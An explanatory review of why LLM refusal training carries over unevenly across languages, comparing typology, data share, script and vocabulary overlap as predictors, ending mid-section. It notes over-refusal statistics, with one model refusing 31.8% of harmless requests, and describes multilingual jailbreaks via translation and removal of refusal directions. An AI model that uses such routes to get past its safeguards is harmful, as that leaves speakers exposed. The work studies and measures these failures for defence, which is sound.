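# Why AI safety training carries over to some languages and not others: linguistic distance, training data, script and vocabulary as predictors

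## How safety training works and what it means for it to transfer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies normally train a model to refuse harmful requests before offering it to the public, and most of that training is in English. The model then refuses harmful requests in other languages too, but more reliably in some than in others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests in English, 0.65% in German and 34.55% in Latvian.

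Safety transfer is the degree to which safety behaviour trained in one language (the source language) appears in another (the target language). Latvian looks like a failure of transfer. German is harder to interpret because Meta lists it among the model's officially supported languages and may have included German examples in the safety training, in which case little had to transfer. Outsiders often cannot tell which languages the safety data covered, so most comparisons of finished models share this uncertainty.

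### From web text to refusals

Training begins with pretraining, for which the developer collects an enormous amount of text, largely from the web. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language with little text in the collection may be split into five or six. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each prediction. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of Latvian or Zulu comes from whatever text in that language the collection included.

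*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how a model is trained, because the team released all of its data and code. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then two shorter stages on selected text, and then post-training, which consists of supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

Most safety training happens in post-training. In supervised finetuning the model practises on requests paired with model replies, and where the request is harmful the reply is a refusal. Preference training adds a contrast: each request comes with two answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and the model learns to favour the chosen one. In the training set that Krasnodębska and colleagues built for 12 European languages, the chosen answer to a harmful request is always a refusal and the rejected answer complies. They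 trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that minimises this quantity for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^{+}$ is the chosen answer and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it. $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss pushes the model, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

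The formula doesn't refer to meaning or language. If every $x$ is in English, training directly adjusts only the model's responses to English requests, and any effect in Latvian occurs because the model processes Latvian requests in a similar way. The amount of safety data is also small compared with pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe except for the reinforcement learning, lists 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs across all subjects. Of these, 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset about when a model should decline requests.

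The data is also overwhelmingly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5%) were only in English, ten were only in Chinese, and 16 combined English with other languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing gap in safety research between English and other languages, including some that have plenty of text.

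Part of the reason is that native speakers who will write or check harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Machine translation keeps the English setting of a request, and a model with good safety training will often refuse to translate a harmful request into Hausa. Researchers still rely on translation. *MPO* (2025), for example, compares languages by sampling 100 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of English preference pairs on safety questions, and translating them with Google Translate.

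### Two refusal rates

A model can respond to a harmful request by refusing, by giving a harmful answer, or by doing neither, such as when it repeats phrases or misreads the question. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The refusal rate on harmful requests is the share that the model refuses. These two rates may not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. A separate refusal rate covers harmless requests, and a high rate there is called over-refusal.

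Suppose a model behaves well in English. The table shows four ways it might behave in another language, X. The numbers are invented, and each row covers 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Harmful: refused | Harmful: answered harmfully | Harmful: nonsense | Harmless: refused | Harmless: answered | Harmless: nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| X, safety transfers | 92 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 92 | 1 |
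| X, safety does not transfer | 45 | 53 | 2 | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| X, model refuses nearly everything | 97 | 3 | 0 | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| X, model mostly writes nonsense | 8 | 4 | 88 | 6 | 7 | 87 |

On attack success rate alone, the model that refuses nearly everything scores slightly better than English and the one that writes nonsense scores the same, though neither is any use to a speaker of X. The 91 refusals of harmless requests reveal the first model's problem. The second rarely refuses harmless requests, but it also refused only 8 harmful ones. A rough single check is to subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. The difference is 91 points in English, 85 where safety transfers, 42 where it does not, 6 where the model refuses nearly everything and 2 where it writes nonsense. If safety transfers, the model keeps its ability to treat harmful and harmless requests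 differently in X.

Real models produce something like these rows. Neuwinger and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba, on harmful requests translated from English into dozens of languages. Both had an attack success rate of 0.4%. GPT-OSS-20B, however, refused 31.8% of the matching harmless requests and Qwen3.5-27B only 3.5%. (The absolute figures are probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but both models faced the same test.)

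Nonsense replies, which can be mistaken for safe ones, are more common in languages that models handle poorly. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) recorded fewer harmful answers but more gibberish and irrelevant replies in conversations machine-translated into isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English. They attribute the lower rate of harmful answers to poor translation, not stronger safeguards. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues more generally that tests with free-form answers often confuse basic grammatical failure with safety in languages with little training support.

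Even together, the two refusal rates don't show why a model does badly in Thai. Safety training may not have carried over to Thai, or the model may never have been good at Thai. To separate these explanations, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with copies that had the refusal behaviour removed, so that weak Thai would affect both versions. In most of the non-English cases, safety training gave less protection and reduced usefulness more than in English. Qwen3-32B lost little usefulness in certain languages, but only because its safety behaviour was rarely triggered there. Some of the lost usefulness didn't appear as refusals, because the safety-trained model complied but gave a less substantial answer.

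### Activations and directions

Some of the evidence comes from inside the models, and two more terms are needed to describe it: activations and directions. As a model reads a request, it turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, a list of four thousand numbers marks a point in a space with four thousand axes. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of its axes, as north-east on a map is a mixture of north and east. One point can lie further along a direction than another.

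To find a direction that has to do with harm, researchers run a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones through the model, average the activations for each batch, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

Researchers can then score a new request by how far its activation $h$ lies along $r$. They can also remove the direction by replacing every $h$ with $h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

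A harmfulness direction is one along which harmful and harmless requests differ, while a refusal direction is one whose strength affects whether the model refuses. Some papers use a single direction for both, which works as long as the model refuses whatever it represents as harmful. The effect of removing such directions makes it fairly clear that they matter for behaviour. In a publicly shared copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed, Krasnodębska and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 74.7% in English, up from 0.6%.

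The same arithmetic applies to a request in any language, so directions are relevant to transfer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that a refusal direction computed from English requests also works in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. A model may therefore have much of what it needs to refuse requests in a language and still not refuse them.

### The 2023 results

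Researchers began studying the uneven transfer of safety training across languages as a subject in its own right in autumn 2023. The models they tested are long out of date, but people still discuss the problem in the terms those studies introduced.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages and submitted them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Human annotators sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and unclear cases. The attack success rate was just under 1% in English. The widely quoted rates are 79% for low-resource languages (those with little digital text) and under 15% for the others.

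That comparison is lopsided because 79% is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages, while "under 15%" is the rate for each better-resourced language alone. When four languages are combined in each group, the rates were 79.04% for low-resource, 21.92% for mid-resource and 10.96% for high-resource languages (excluding English). Individually, the low-resource languages ranged from 15.96% for Guarani to 53.08% for Zulu. The gap between groups was real and large, but rates also varied widely within the low-resource group, and Guarani's was only slightly above the 13.27% for Bengali, a mid-resource language.

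Unclear replies explain part of the spread in attack success rates. About two thirds of the replies to Hmong and Guarani requests were unclear. GPT-4 refused only 4.62% of the Hmong requests, fewer than in any other language, yet Hmong ranks well below Zulu by attack success rate. Among the clear replies, 86% were harmful in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu and 47% in Guarani. This calculation is crude, because the unclear replies might have split differently had they made sense, but it changes the ranking. The study included no harmless requests, so it could not measure over-refusal.

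Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource tiers, and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT's answers were unsafe 4.34% of the time in the high-resource languages and 14.92% in the low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 3.60% and 10.16%. The often-repeated claim that low-resource languages are about three times as risky as high-resource ones comes from these results. In English, both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time.

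Here too, a single language, Bengali, accounts for much of the low-resource result. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali requests, so the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only about 8%, less than the medium tier's 11.32%. GPT-4's results fit the tiers better. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), a third study from the same months, tested ChatGPT in ten widely spoken languages and also found Bengali the worst, with 37.4% unsafe answers against 1.0% in English. The tiers also vary between studies, since Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource.

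Deng and colleagues plausibly suggested that a model learns its languages during pretraining but the later safety training does not cover them all, so the model can answer harmful requests in languages where it has not learned to refuse them. That would explain why there is a gap in safety between languages, but not why it is wider in Bengali than in Swahili. Yong and colleagues said they could show the failure but not its cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages. Nearly three years later, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, still listed several causes, including uneven pretraining coverage, too little preference data in the languages concerned, and poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety.

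The main properties that might predict where safety training will fail are a language's structural distance from the source language, its share of the pretraining data, its script, and the vocabulary of word pieces it shares with the source language. These properties are usually correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. However, all four low-resource languages in the GPT-4 study use the Latin alphabet, so a foreign script cannot explain why safety training failed in them.

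What transfer depends on affects how a developer with a limited budget should spend it. If it depends on pretraining share, safety examples in Hmong may do little until the model has read more Hmong, so the money should go to collecting ordinary text. If it depends on structural distance, safety data in one well-chosen language might protect several similar ones, and the developer could cover far more speakers with the same number of examples. If it depends on script or shared vocabulary, the developer should change the tokenizer or the form in which text reaches the model.

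## The four explanations and how each is measured

To test an explanation of uneven safety transfer, researchers have to turn it into a number for each language. These numbers are only rough measures of the explanations, and some apparent disagreements between studies come from how the explanations were measured.

### Typological distance

English safety training affects another language only to the extent that the model processes the two languages alike. According to the distance explanation, that depends on how similar the languages are in structure. Dutch builds sentences much as English does, but Latvian uses case endings to mark who does what to whom, and a model may need partly different processing to interpret them. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) also describes how training that improves performance in one language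 can worsen it in another when very different languages share a model's capacity.

Researchers measure structural difference using databases compiled by linguists. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) lists properties such as the usual order of verb and object. URIEL, a larger knowledge base, merges WALS with other sources and represents each language as a vector of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature. Researchers can query URIEL with the software lang2vec. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023) describes WALS and lang2vec as the established measures in this field.

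Take four features: verb before object, prepositions, adjective before noun, and five or more noun classes. English has the first three, so its vector is $u = (1,1,1,0)$. Swahili has all but the third, so $v = (1,1,0,1)$. The cosine distance is

$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.33$$

The 2 in the numerator is the number of features that both languages have, and each $\sqrt{3}$ is the length of a vector with three ones. Features that both languages lack add nothing to their similarity.

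Some studies instead use the angle between the vectors, scaled to a maximum of 1, which gives 0.54 for the same pair. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) found that lang2vec's documentation described the cosine, while URIEL's described an angle. The angle reproduced 93% of URIEL's published syntactic distances and the cosine only 24%. Both measures rank languages in the same order but space them differently, which can change the results of a regression.

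Missing values distort the distances more. Toossi and colleagues inferred that URIEL treats a missing value as 0. If the entry for Swahili prepositions were missing, the distance above would rise from 0.33 to 0.59. A language with no data gets a vector of ones, so any two such languages appear identical. URIEL has no typological features for 31% of its 4,005 languages. The gaps are mostly in low-resource languages, so part of any link between distance and poor safety could reflect poor documentation instead.

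Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *URIEL+*, which lowers the typological distance between Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other easily, from 0.90 out of 1 to 0.00. It also adds morphology (how words change form). But 87% of the values in the merged table were missing, and users can choose an algorithm to estimate them. In a quality test, an algorithm that borrows values from similar languages was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for filling in the average. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) follows what is now common practice by combining URIEL+ angles with estimated values for languages such as Guarani and Jinghpaw.

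Genealogical relatedness, or shared descent, does not guarantee similar grammar. English and Hindi both descend from Proto-Indo-European, but Hindi puts the verb last and uses postpositions, as does Telugu, which belongs to an unrelated family. URIEL records descent as a list of family memberships. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) object in *Modality Matching Matters* that this gives the close tie between German and English the same weight as the remote one between German and Hindi. They also point out that typological vectors treat correlated features, such as verb-final and verb-medial order, as independent.

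Combining hundreds of language features into one distance may also discard most of the useful information. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, predicted how much pretraining in one language helps another, which concerns general ability rather than safety. For languages held out of the fit, a single similarity score correlated with the true values at only 0.04. A flexible model using all 387 features reached 0.71, although a model using script, family, region and Wikipedia size came close, at 0.62. A study may therefore find no effect of "distance" only because its distance measure summarized the features poorly.

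### Pretraining data share

According to the data explanation, whether refusals carry over depends on how much of the target language the model read in pretraining. With enough text, the model represents a harmful request in that language much as it represents the English one, so it refuses both. With very little text, the model may not understand the request well enough to refuse it or answer it. Attack success could therefore peak in languages the model knows only moderately well and fall again in those where it mostly writes nonsense. A straight line fitted to attack success against the amount of pretraining text would miss such a peak.

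Most developers don't publish how much of their training data is in each language, so researchers use each language's share of Common Crawl instead. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many pretraining datasets draw on. According to its notes on Hugging Face, a program called CLD2 guesses the language of each HTML page. CLD2 can report up to three languages per page, but only the main one counts towards the share. The share is therefore a proportion of pages rather than words. CLD2 recognises 160 languages, and any others have no share.

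*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) lists the shares of the 24 official EU languages. English has 43.79%, German 5.29%, Latvian 0.088% and Maltese 0.0044%, so German's share is about 1,200 times that of Maltese. Because the range is so wide, it makes sense to use the logarithm of the share, which counts each tenfold increase equally. Many studies instead sort languages into resource tiers: high above 1%, medium from 0.1% to 1%, and low below 0.1%. This puts Czech (1.03%) in the same tier as English but separates Latvian from Estonian (0.129%).

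Some studies use a different rule. Yong and colleagues classed Hindi as a high-resource language in their GPT-4 study, using a taxonomy that also considers labelled data (examples that people have annotated). Hindi is medium-resource in Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, which goes by Common Crawl share. Wikipedia size is another possible measure, but *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that it is often a poor guide to how much text a language has.

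The proxy can also be wrong for a particular model. Yoo and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B, which has a Chinese developer, and they expect Chinese to make up a larger share of its training data than of Common Crawl. A language's share also doesn't measure how much text there is, since ten times as much training data with the same mixture contains ten times as much Latvian. Finally, text in one language can help a model with related languages. A model trained on very little Afrikaans has usually been trained on plenty of Dutch, which a figure for Afrikaans alone leaves out.

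### Script

Script is the easiest property to record, since two languages either share a writing system or they don't. Sharing a script might matter for two different reasons.

Script may affect transfer in two ways. First, languages with the same letters can share names, loanwords and pieces of words, so script matters here mainly because it allows subword overlap. Second, some scripts take more bytes to encode. Shani and colleagues explain that in UTF-8, the standard way to store text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what a reader sees as one character may combine several units of three bytes each. Tokenizers that build their word pieces from bytes tend to split such text into more fragments, so a fixed number of training tokens holds less content.

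Hindi takes many tokens to encode whatever the source language is, so safety training in Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, would not change that. When English is the only source, however, the languages written in a different script are almost the same ones that take many tokens to encode, so a simple same-or-different script variable mixes the two effects.

Script is strictly a property of a text, not of a language. For example, many people write South Asian languages in Latin letters as well as in the native script. Script is therefore the only one of the four properties that an experimenter can easily change without changing the language.

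### Subword overlap

A token starts out as the same list of numbers whatever language it appears in. If English safety training changes how the model responds to a token, the change can also affect how it responds to a Dutch request containing that token.

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens that two languages share by the number of distinct tokens in both together:

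$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the English vocabulary is {water, the, inter, nation, al, ing} and the Dutch one is {water, de, inter, nation, aal, ing}. They share four tokens and have eight distinct tokens in total, so $J = 4/8 = 0.5$. A Russian vocabulary in Cyrillic would share none of these tokens, though real corpora always share some digits, punctuation and foreign names.

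The index $J$ depends on the tokenizer, so the same two languages can overlap more in one model than in another. It can also be low simply because one language has little text. If a large English sample contains 12 distinct tokens and a small Dutch sample contains 4, all of which also occur in the English sample, $J$ is only 0.33. Dividing the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct Dutch tokens alone would give 1, and that version arguably fits the causal explanation better. A shared token can also have different meanings in the two languages. For example, *Gift* means "poison" in German.

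Some studies instead use lexical distance, which is based on how similar the words for basic concepts look across languages in standardised lists. It doesn't depend on the tokenizer or the amount of web text, but it doesn't measure the model's input.

### Safety-data coverage

All four explanations assume that the safety training was in a language other than the target language. If the safety data also included the target language, as it may have included German for Llama 3.1, there is little transfer to explain. Safety-data coverage is therefore a competing explanation to all four. It can be measured as a yes-or-no variable or, better, as the number of safety examples in the target language.

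Developers' lists of supported languages are at best a hint about how much training data each language had. Kanepajs and colleagues tried to find out which EU languages five products supported in 2024 and found it hard to learn even what "support" involved. The companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini claimed 22 of the 24 EU languages, while Meta listed six for Llama 3.

A language can be included in safety training data and still be poorly covered. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets, one language at a time. The audit found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. In one project that put both languages through identical steps, the Hausa translations fell below the project's own quality threshold, while the Swahili ones passed comfortably.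 Safety data coverage broadly follows a language's share of pretraining data, but not exactly, and a study that doesn't measure coverage may attribute the effects of safety examples to pretraining text.

### Properties of a pair and properties of one language

Typological distance, shared script and subword overlap describe a pair of languages. Czech, for example, is close to Slovak and far from Vietnamese. Data share describes a single language, as does safety-data coverage within a given model. Slovak makes up 0.40% of Common Crawl whichever language the safety training used. An experiment that does safety training in several source languages can therefore separate explanations that a comparison of finished models cannot.

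Let $T_{st}$ be the safety transfer from source $s$ to target $t$. It could be, for instance, how much training in $s$ widens the gap in $t$ between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. A regression on all four predictors is

$$T_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \beta_1 D_{st} + \beta_2 W_{st} + \beta_3 J_{st} + \beta_4 \log P_t + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $D_{st}$ is typological distance, $W_{st}$ is 1 if the languages share a script and 0 otherwise, $J_{st}$ is subword overlap, and $P_t$ is the target's data share. The source effect $\alpha_s$ measures how good a source $s$ is across all targets, the target effect $\gamma_t$ measures how easy $t$ is to protect whatever the source, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder.

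A source effect is worth including. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that refusal directions carry over broadly from languages in which the model is already at least partly safe, while directions from languages in which it is strongly misaligned fail on every target. Distance, shared script and the Jaccard index cannot explain this one-way pattern, because they are the same whichever language in a pair is the source.

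The trouble comes with $\beta_4$. For any number $k$,

$$\gamma_t + \beta_4\log P_t = (\gamma_t - k\log P_t) + (\beta_4 + k)\log P_t$$

Every value of $\beta_4$ therefore fits the results equally well, because the target effects can adjust to compensate. The target effects completely absorb the target's data share, safety-data coverage and encoding cost, and the source effects absorb the source's data share. The effects of pair properties can still be estimated because these properties vary between sources for the same target.

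Four invented transfer scores show why:

| | Tested in Slovak | Tested in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Czech | 85 | 75 |
| Trained in German | 70 | 80 |

Slovak scores 10 points above Dutch after training in Czech and 10 points below it after training in German, a swing of 20. Suppose the model had read more Dutch, and this added 5 points to both Dutch scores. Slovak would then be 5 points ahead after training in Czech and 15 behind after training in German, so the swing would still be 20. The swing must therefore come from how the training and test languages are paired.

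Data share may well be the main reason some target effects are higher than others, and researchers can compare the estimated $\gamma_t$ with $\log P_t$ afterwards. But that comparison has only one point per language and doesn't separate data share from coverage or anything else about the language. Data share could also change how much distance matters, for example if safety training in a distant language carries over to Slovak when the model has been trained on plenty of Slovak text. The interaction term $D_{st}\times\log P_t$ captures this and stays in the regression because it varies by pair. Researchers should leave out cases where source and target are the same language, since their zero distance and complete overlap could create a strong "pair effect" by themselves.

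All of this requires more than one source language. If English is the only one, $D_{st}$, $W_{st}$ and $J_{st}$ each take a single value per target, so the target effects absorb them too. Most studies have only one source language and must drop the target effects. The 12-language training experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, discussed later, is valuable mainly because it has several.

### Why the predictors are hard to separate

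Without target effects, all the predictors are used to explain the same differences between languages, and in real languages the predictors are correlated. In Yoo and colleagues' list, which is typical, seven of the nine languages with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl use a non-Latin script, and the other two, Javanese and Swahili, are unrelated to English. Of the eleven non-English languages above 1%, eight use the Latin alphabet, and six of those are Germanic or Romance.

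The cost in precision is easy to calculate. If two predictors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by the variance inflation factor:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

For $r = 0.8$, this factor is $1/(1-0.64)$, or about 2.8. Thirty languages then give about the same precision for each coefficient as eleven would if the predictors were uncorrelated. At $r = 0.95$, the factor is above 10. With more than two predictors, $r^2$ is replaced by the share of one predictor's variation that all the others together explain.

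*Lost in Translation?* (2026) attributes a safety gap between European and Indic languages to linguistic distance. Attack success rates were below 5% in French, German and Spanish and four to five times as high in Gujarati and Kannada, though the European figures come from a different study. Gujarati and Kannada also have their own scripts and far less web text, so any of the explanations would have predicted the gap. Philippy and colleagues describe the same problem in research on ordinary language tasks, where language pairs with little shared vocabulary mostly had different word orders too.

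Including both predictors in one regression helps separate their effects, but less than it seems to. For each of 30 languages, Yoo and colleagues measured how closely the direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that separates normal assistant behaviour from role-play matches the English one. Both a language's share of Common Crawl and its lexical distance from English correlated with the match. With both in the regression, share remained a strong predictor ($p < 0.001$) and lexical distance did not ($p = 0.176$). This supports their conclusion that lexical closeness to English doesn't explain the effect of data share. It doesn't show that distance has no effect, because the estimate is imprecise and word lists don't measure grammar. When two predictors are correlated, a regression also tends to attribute some of the effect of the less accurately measured one to the other.

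### Languages on which the explanations disagree

Languages that break the usual pattern are the most informative. The table shows the safety transfer from English that each explanation predicts. The shares come from Marx and Dunaiski for Afrikaans and Swahili, from Kanepajs and colleagues for Croatian and Bulgarian, and from Yoo and colleagues' tiers for the rest. The predictions for distance and overlap are rough judgements, because distance depends on the features used and overlap depends on the tokenizer.

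| Language | Script | Structure, compared with English | Common Crawl share | Distance predicts | Data share predicts | Script predicts | Overlap predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | Latin | close | 0.0095% | good | poor | good | good |
| Swahili | Latin | distant | 0.0095% | poor | poor | good | fair |
| Vietnamese | Latin | distant | above 1% | poor | good | good | fair |
| Chinese | Chinese | distant | above 1% | poor | good | poor | poor |
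| Croatian | Latin | moderate | 0.21% | fair | fair | good | fair |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | moderate | 0.30% | fair | fair | poor | poor |

The table has no column for safety-data coverage because it varies by developer. This coverage is most likely to make the predictions wrong for Chinese and Vietnamese, which have enough users that a company may have collected safety examples in them.

Swahili and Vietnamese share a script and are both distant from English, so much better transfer to Vietnamese would suggest that data share or coverage was the reason. Croatian and Bulgarian are related and have similar data shares, but Bulgarian is written in Cyrillic. Bulgarian also has slightly more text and, like English, has a definite article and almost no case endings on nouns. If transfer to Bulgarian were still worse than to Croatian, script or overlap would be the likely reason, though this pair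 could not show which.

Afrikaans and Swahili may not be evenly matched on training data, though they seem to be the best pair for testing the effect of linguistic distance. They use the same script and have the same data share to four decimal places, but the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) ranks Afrikaans above Swahili among African languages in both Wikipedia and FineWeb2, a large web dataset. Afrikaans also benefits from the Dutch in models' training data. Better transfer to Afrikaans would therefore fit the distance explanation without ruling out the data explanation.

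## What predicts transfer in ordinary language tasks

Safety researchers took their hypotheses about transfer from older work on tasks such as parsing. In the usual experiment, researchers train a multilingual model on labelled examples of a task in one language, then test it in another language for which it was given no labelled examples. The task might be part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on), parsing (working out which words depend on which), named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations) or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Researchers know exactly which languages the labelled data covered and can repeat the training in many source languages, so they can compare the predictors more directly than in most safety studies.

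### Early rankings and the dispute over shared vocabulary

In 2019, Lin and colleagues built LangRank, a program that learned to rank possible source languages for a given target using features such as word overlap, dataset size and linguistic distance. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) reports that the most useful features depended on the task. For part-of-speech tagging, they were the size of the dataset and the variety of its words. For entity linking, which matches names to entries in a knowledge base, they were geographic and syntactic distance.

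Many of the studies that followed used mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual models from Google and Facebook that fill in missing words instead of writing text. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), in *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, finetuned mBERT on natural language inference in each of 15 languages and tested it in the others. Accuracy correlated at −0.32 with syntactic distance and −0.34 with genealogical distance, so transfer was somewhat better between similar languages. With English as the only source, the correlation with syntactic distance was −0.74. This may partly be because languages closer to English are easier for the model for other reasons, such as plentiful text. Using one source also removes the variation between good and bad sources, which could strengthen the correlation by itself.

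Findings on vocabulary overlap were contradictory. A review by Philippy and colleagues lists two studies of mBERT in which transfer hardly depended on overlap and another, with more tasks but fewer languages, in which it did. Controlled experiments also gave conflicting results. Researchers can remove overlap by giving every shared token a different ID in one of the languages, which leaves the text otherwise unchanged. Two teams that varied overlap artificially found no significant effect, but a third, using a similar set-up, found that overlap helped, especially when the source language had little pretraining text.

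The review's explanation relies on an experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, who tested transfer from artificially altered English to ordinary English, which let them vary token overlap and word order separately. Overlap mattered most when the word orders differed. The two teams that found no effect had mostly used languages with similar word order. The one exception was English and Hindi, which share so few tokens that removing the overlap could hardly matter. Shared tokens may therefore help a model connect two languages mainly when it can't rely on similar sentence structure.

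Experiments that shuffle the words of a sentence probably exaggerate how much word order affects transfer between real languages. Randomly shuffling or reversing the words harms transfer far more than rearranging them into the order of another real language, and no natural language is a shuffled version of English.

Later experiments on overlap haven't settled the matter. Kallini and colleagues (2025) varied whether the tokens that two languages share also have similar meanings. Shani and colleagues report that sharing could help even when the meanings were unrelated, as with *Gift* in English and German. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, instead emphasise that similar meaning mattered more than overlap alone. Both can be true if any sharing helps and shared meaning helps more.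 The same 2026 paper also cites a 2023 study in which overlap harmed performance on syntax. An older experiment found that bilingual models transferred better with two separate vocabularies than with a joint one, but each separate vocabulary was as large as the joint one, so those models had twice as many tokens.

### Shared names in African languages

Beukman and Fokam (2023), in *Analysing Cross-Lingual Transfer in Low-Resourced African Named Entity Recognition*, found that overlap had a much stronger effect. They finetuned XLM-R to recognise names in news text in each of ten African languages and tested it in the other nine. Performance correlated with the overlap between the two languages' datasets at 0.73, compared with −0.30 for genealogical distance and −0.23 for syntactic distance.

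However, the study measured overlap by counting words that both datasets label as the same type of entity, not the subword overlap defined earlier. "John" counts if it is a person's name in both the Hausa and the Swahili data, but not if it is part of a company's name in one of them. International words such as "Africa", "Google" and numbers made up about 69% of the overlapping words, but only about 35% of entity words overall. A model that has learned from Hausa examples that "Nairobi" is a place can label it correctly in Swahili without connecting the two languages in any other way.

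Beukman and Fokam found a similar correlation when they counted only local words, so the effect isn't limited to English names. But it still depends on test words appearing in the training data, which matters a lot when the task is to label individual words. A loanword that appears in English safety examples could similarly help a model refuse a request, though most of the request would have no such match. Even name labelling could transfer without overlap. Amharic has its own script and shared no entity words with the other languages, yet a model finetuned on it did reasonably well in Swahili, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. They suggest that this is because XLM-R's pretraining included Amharic, Swahili, Hausa and English, which Nigerian Pidgin resembles.

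### Transfer between 38 languages in pretraining

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied transfer on a much larger scale, with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They looked at pretraining, and asked how much text in one language helps a model predict text in another. Their score for transfer from source $s$ to target $t$ is equivalent to

$$\text{BTS}_{s\to t} = \frac{2d - n}{d}$$

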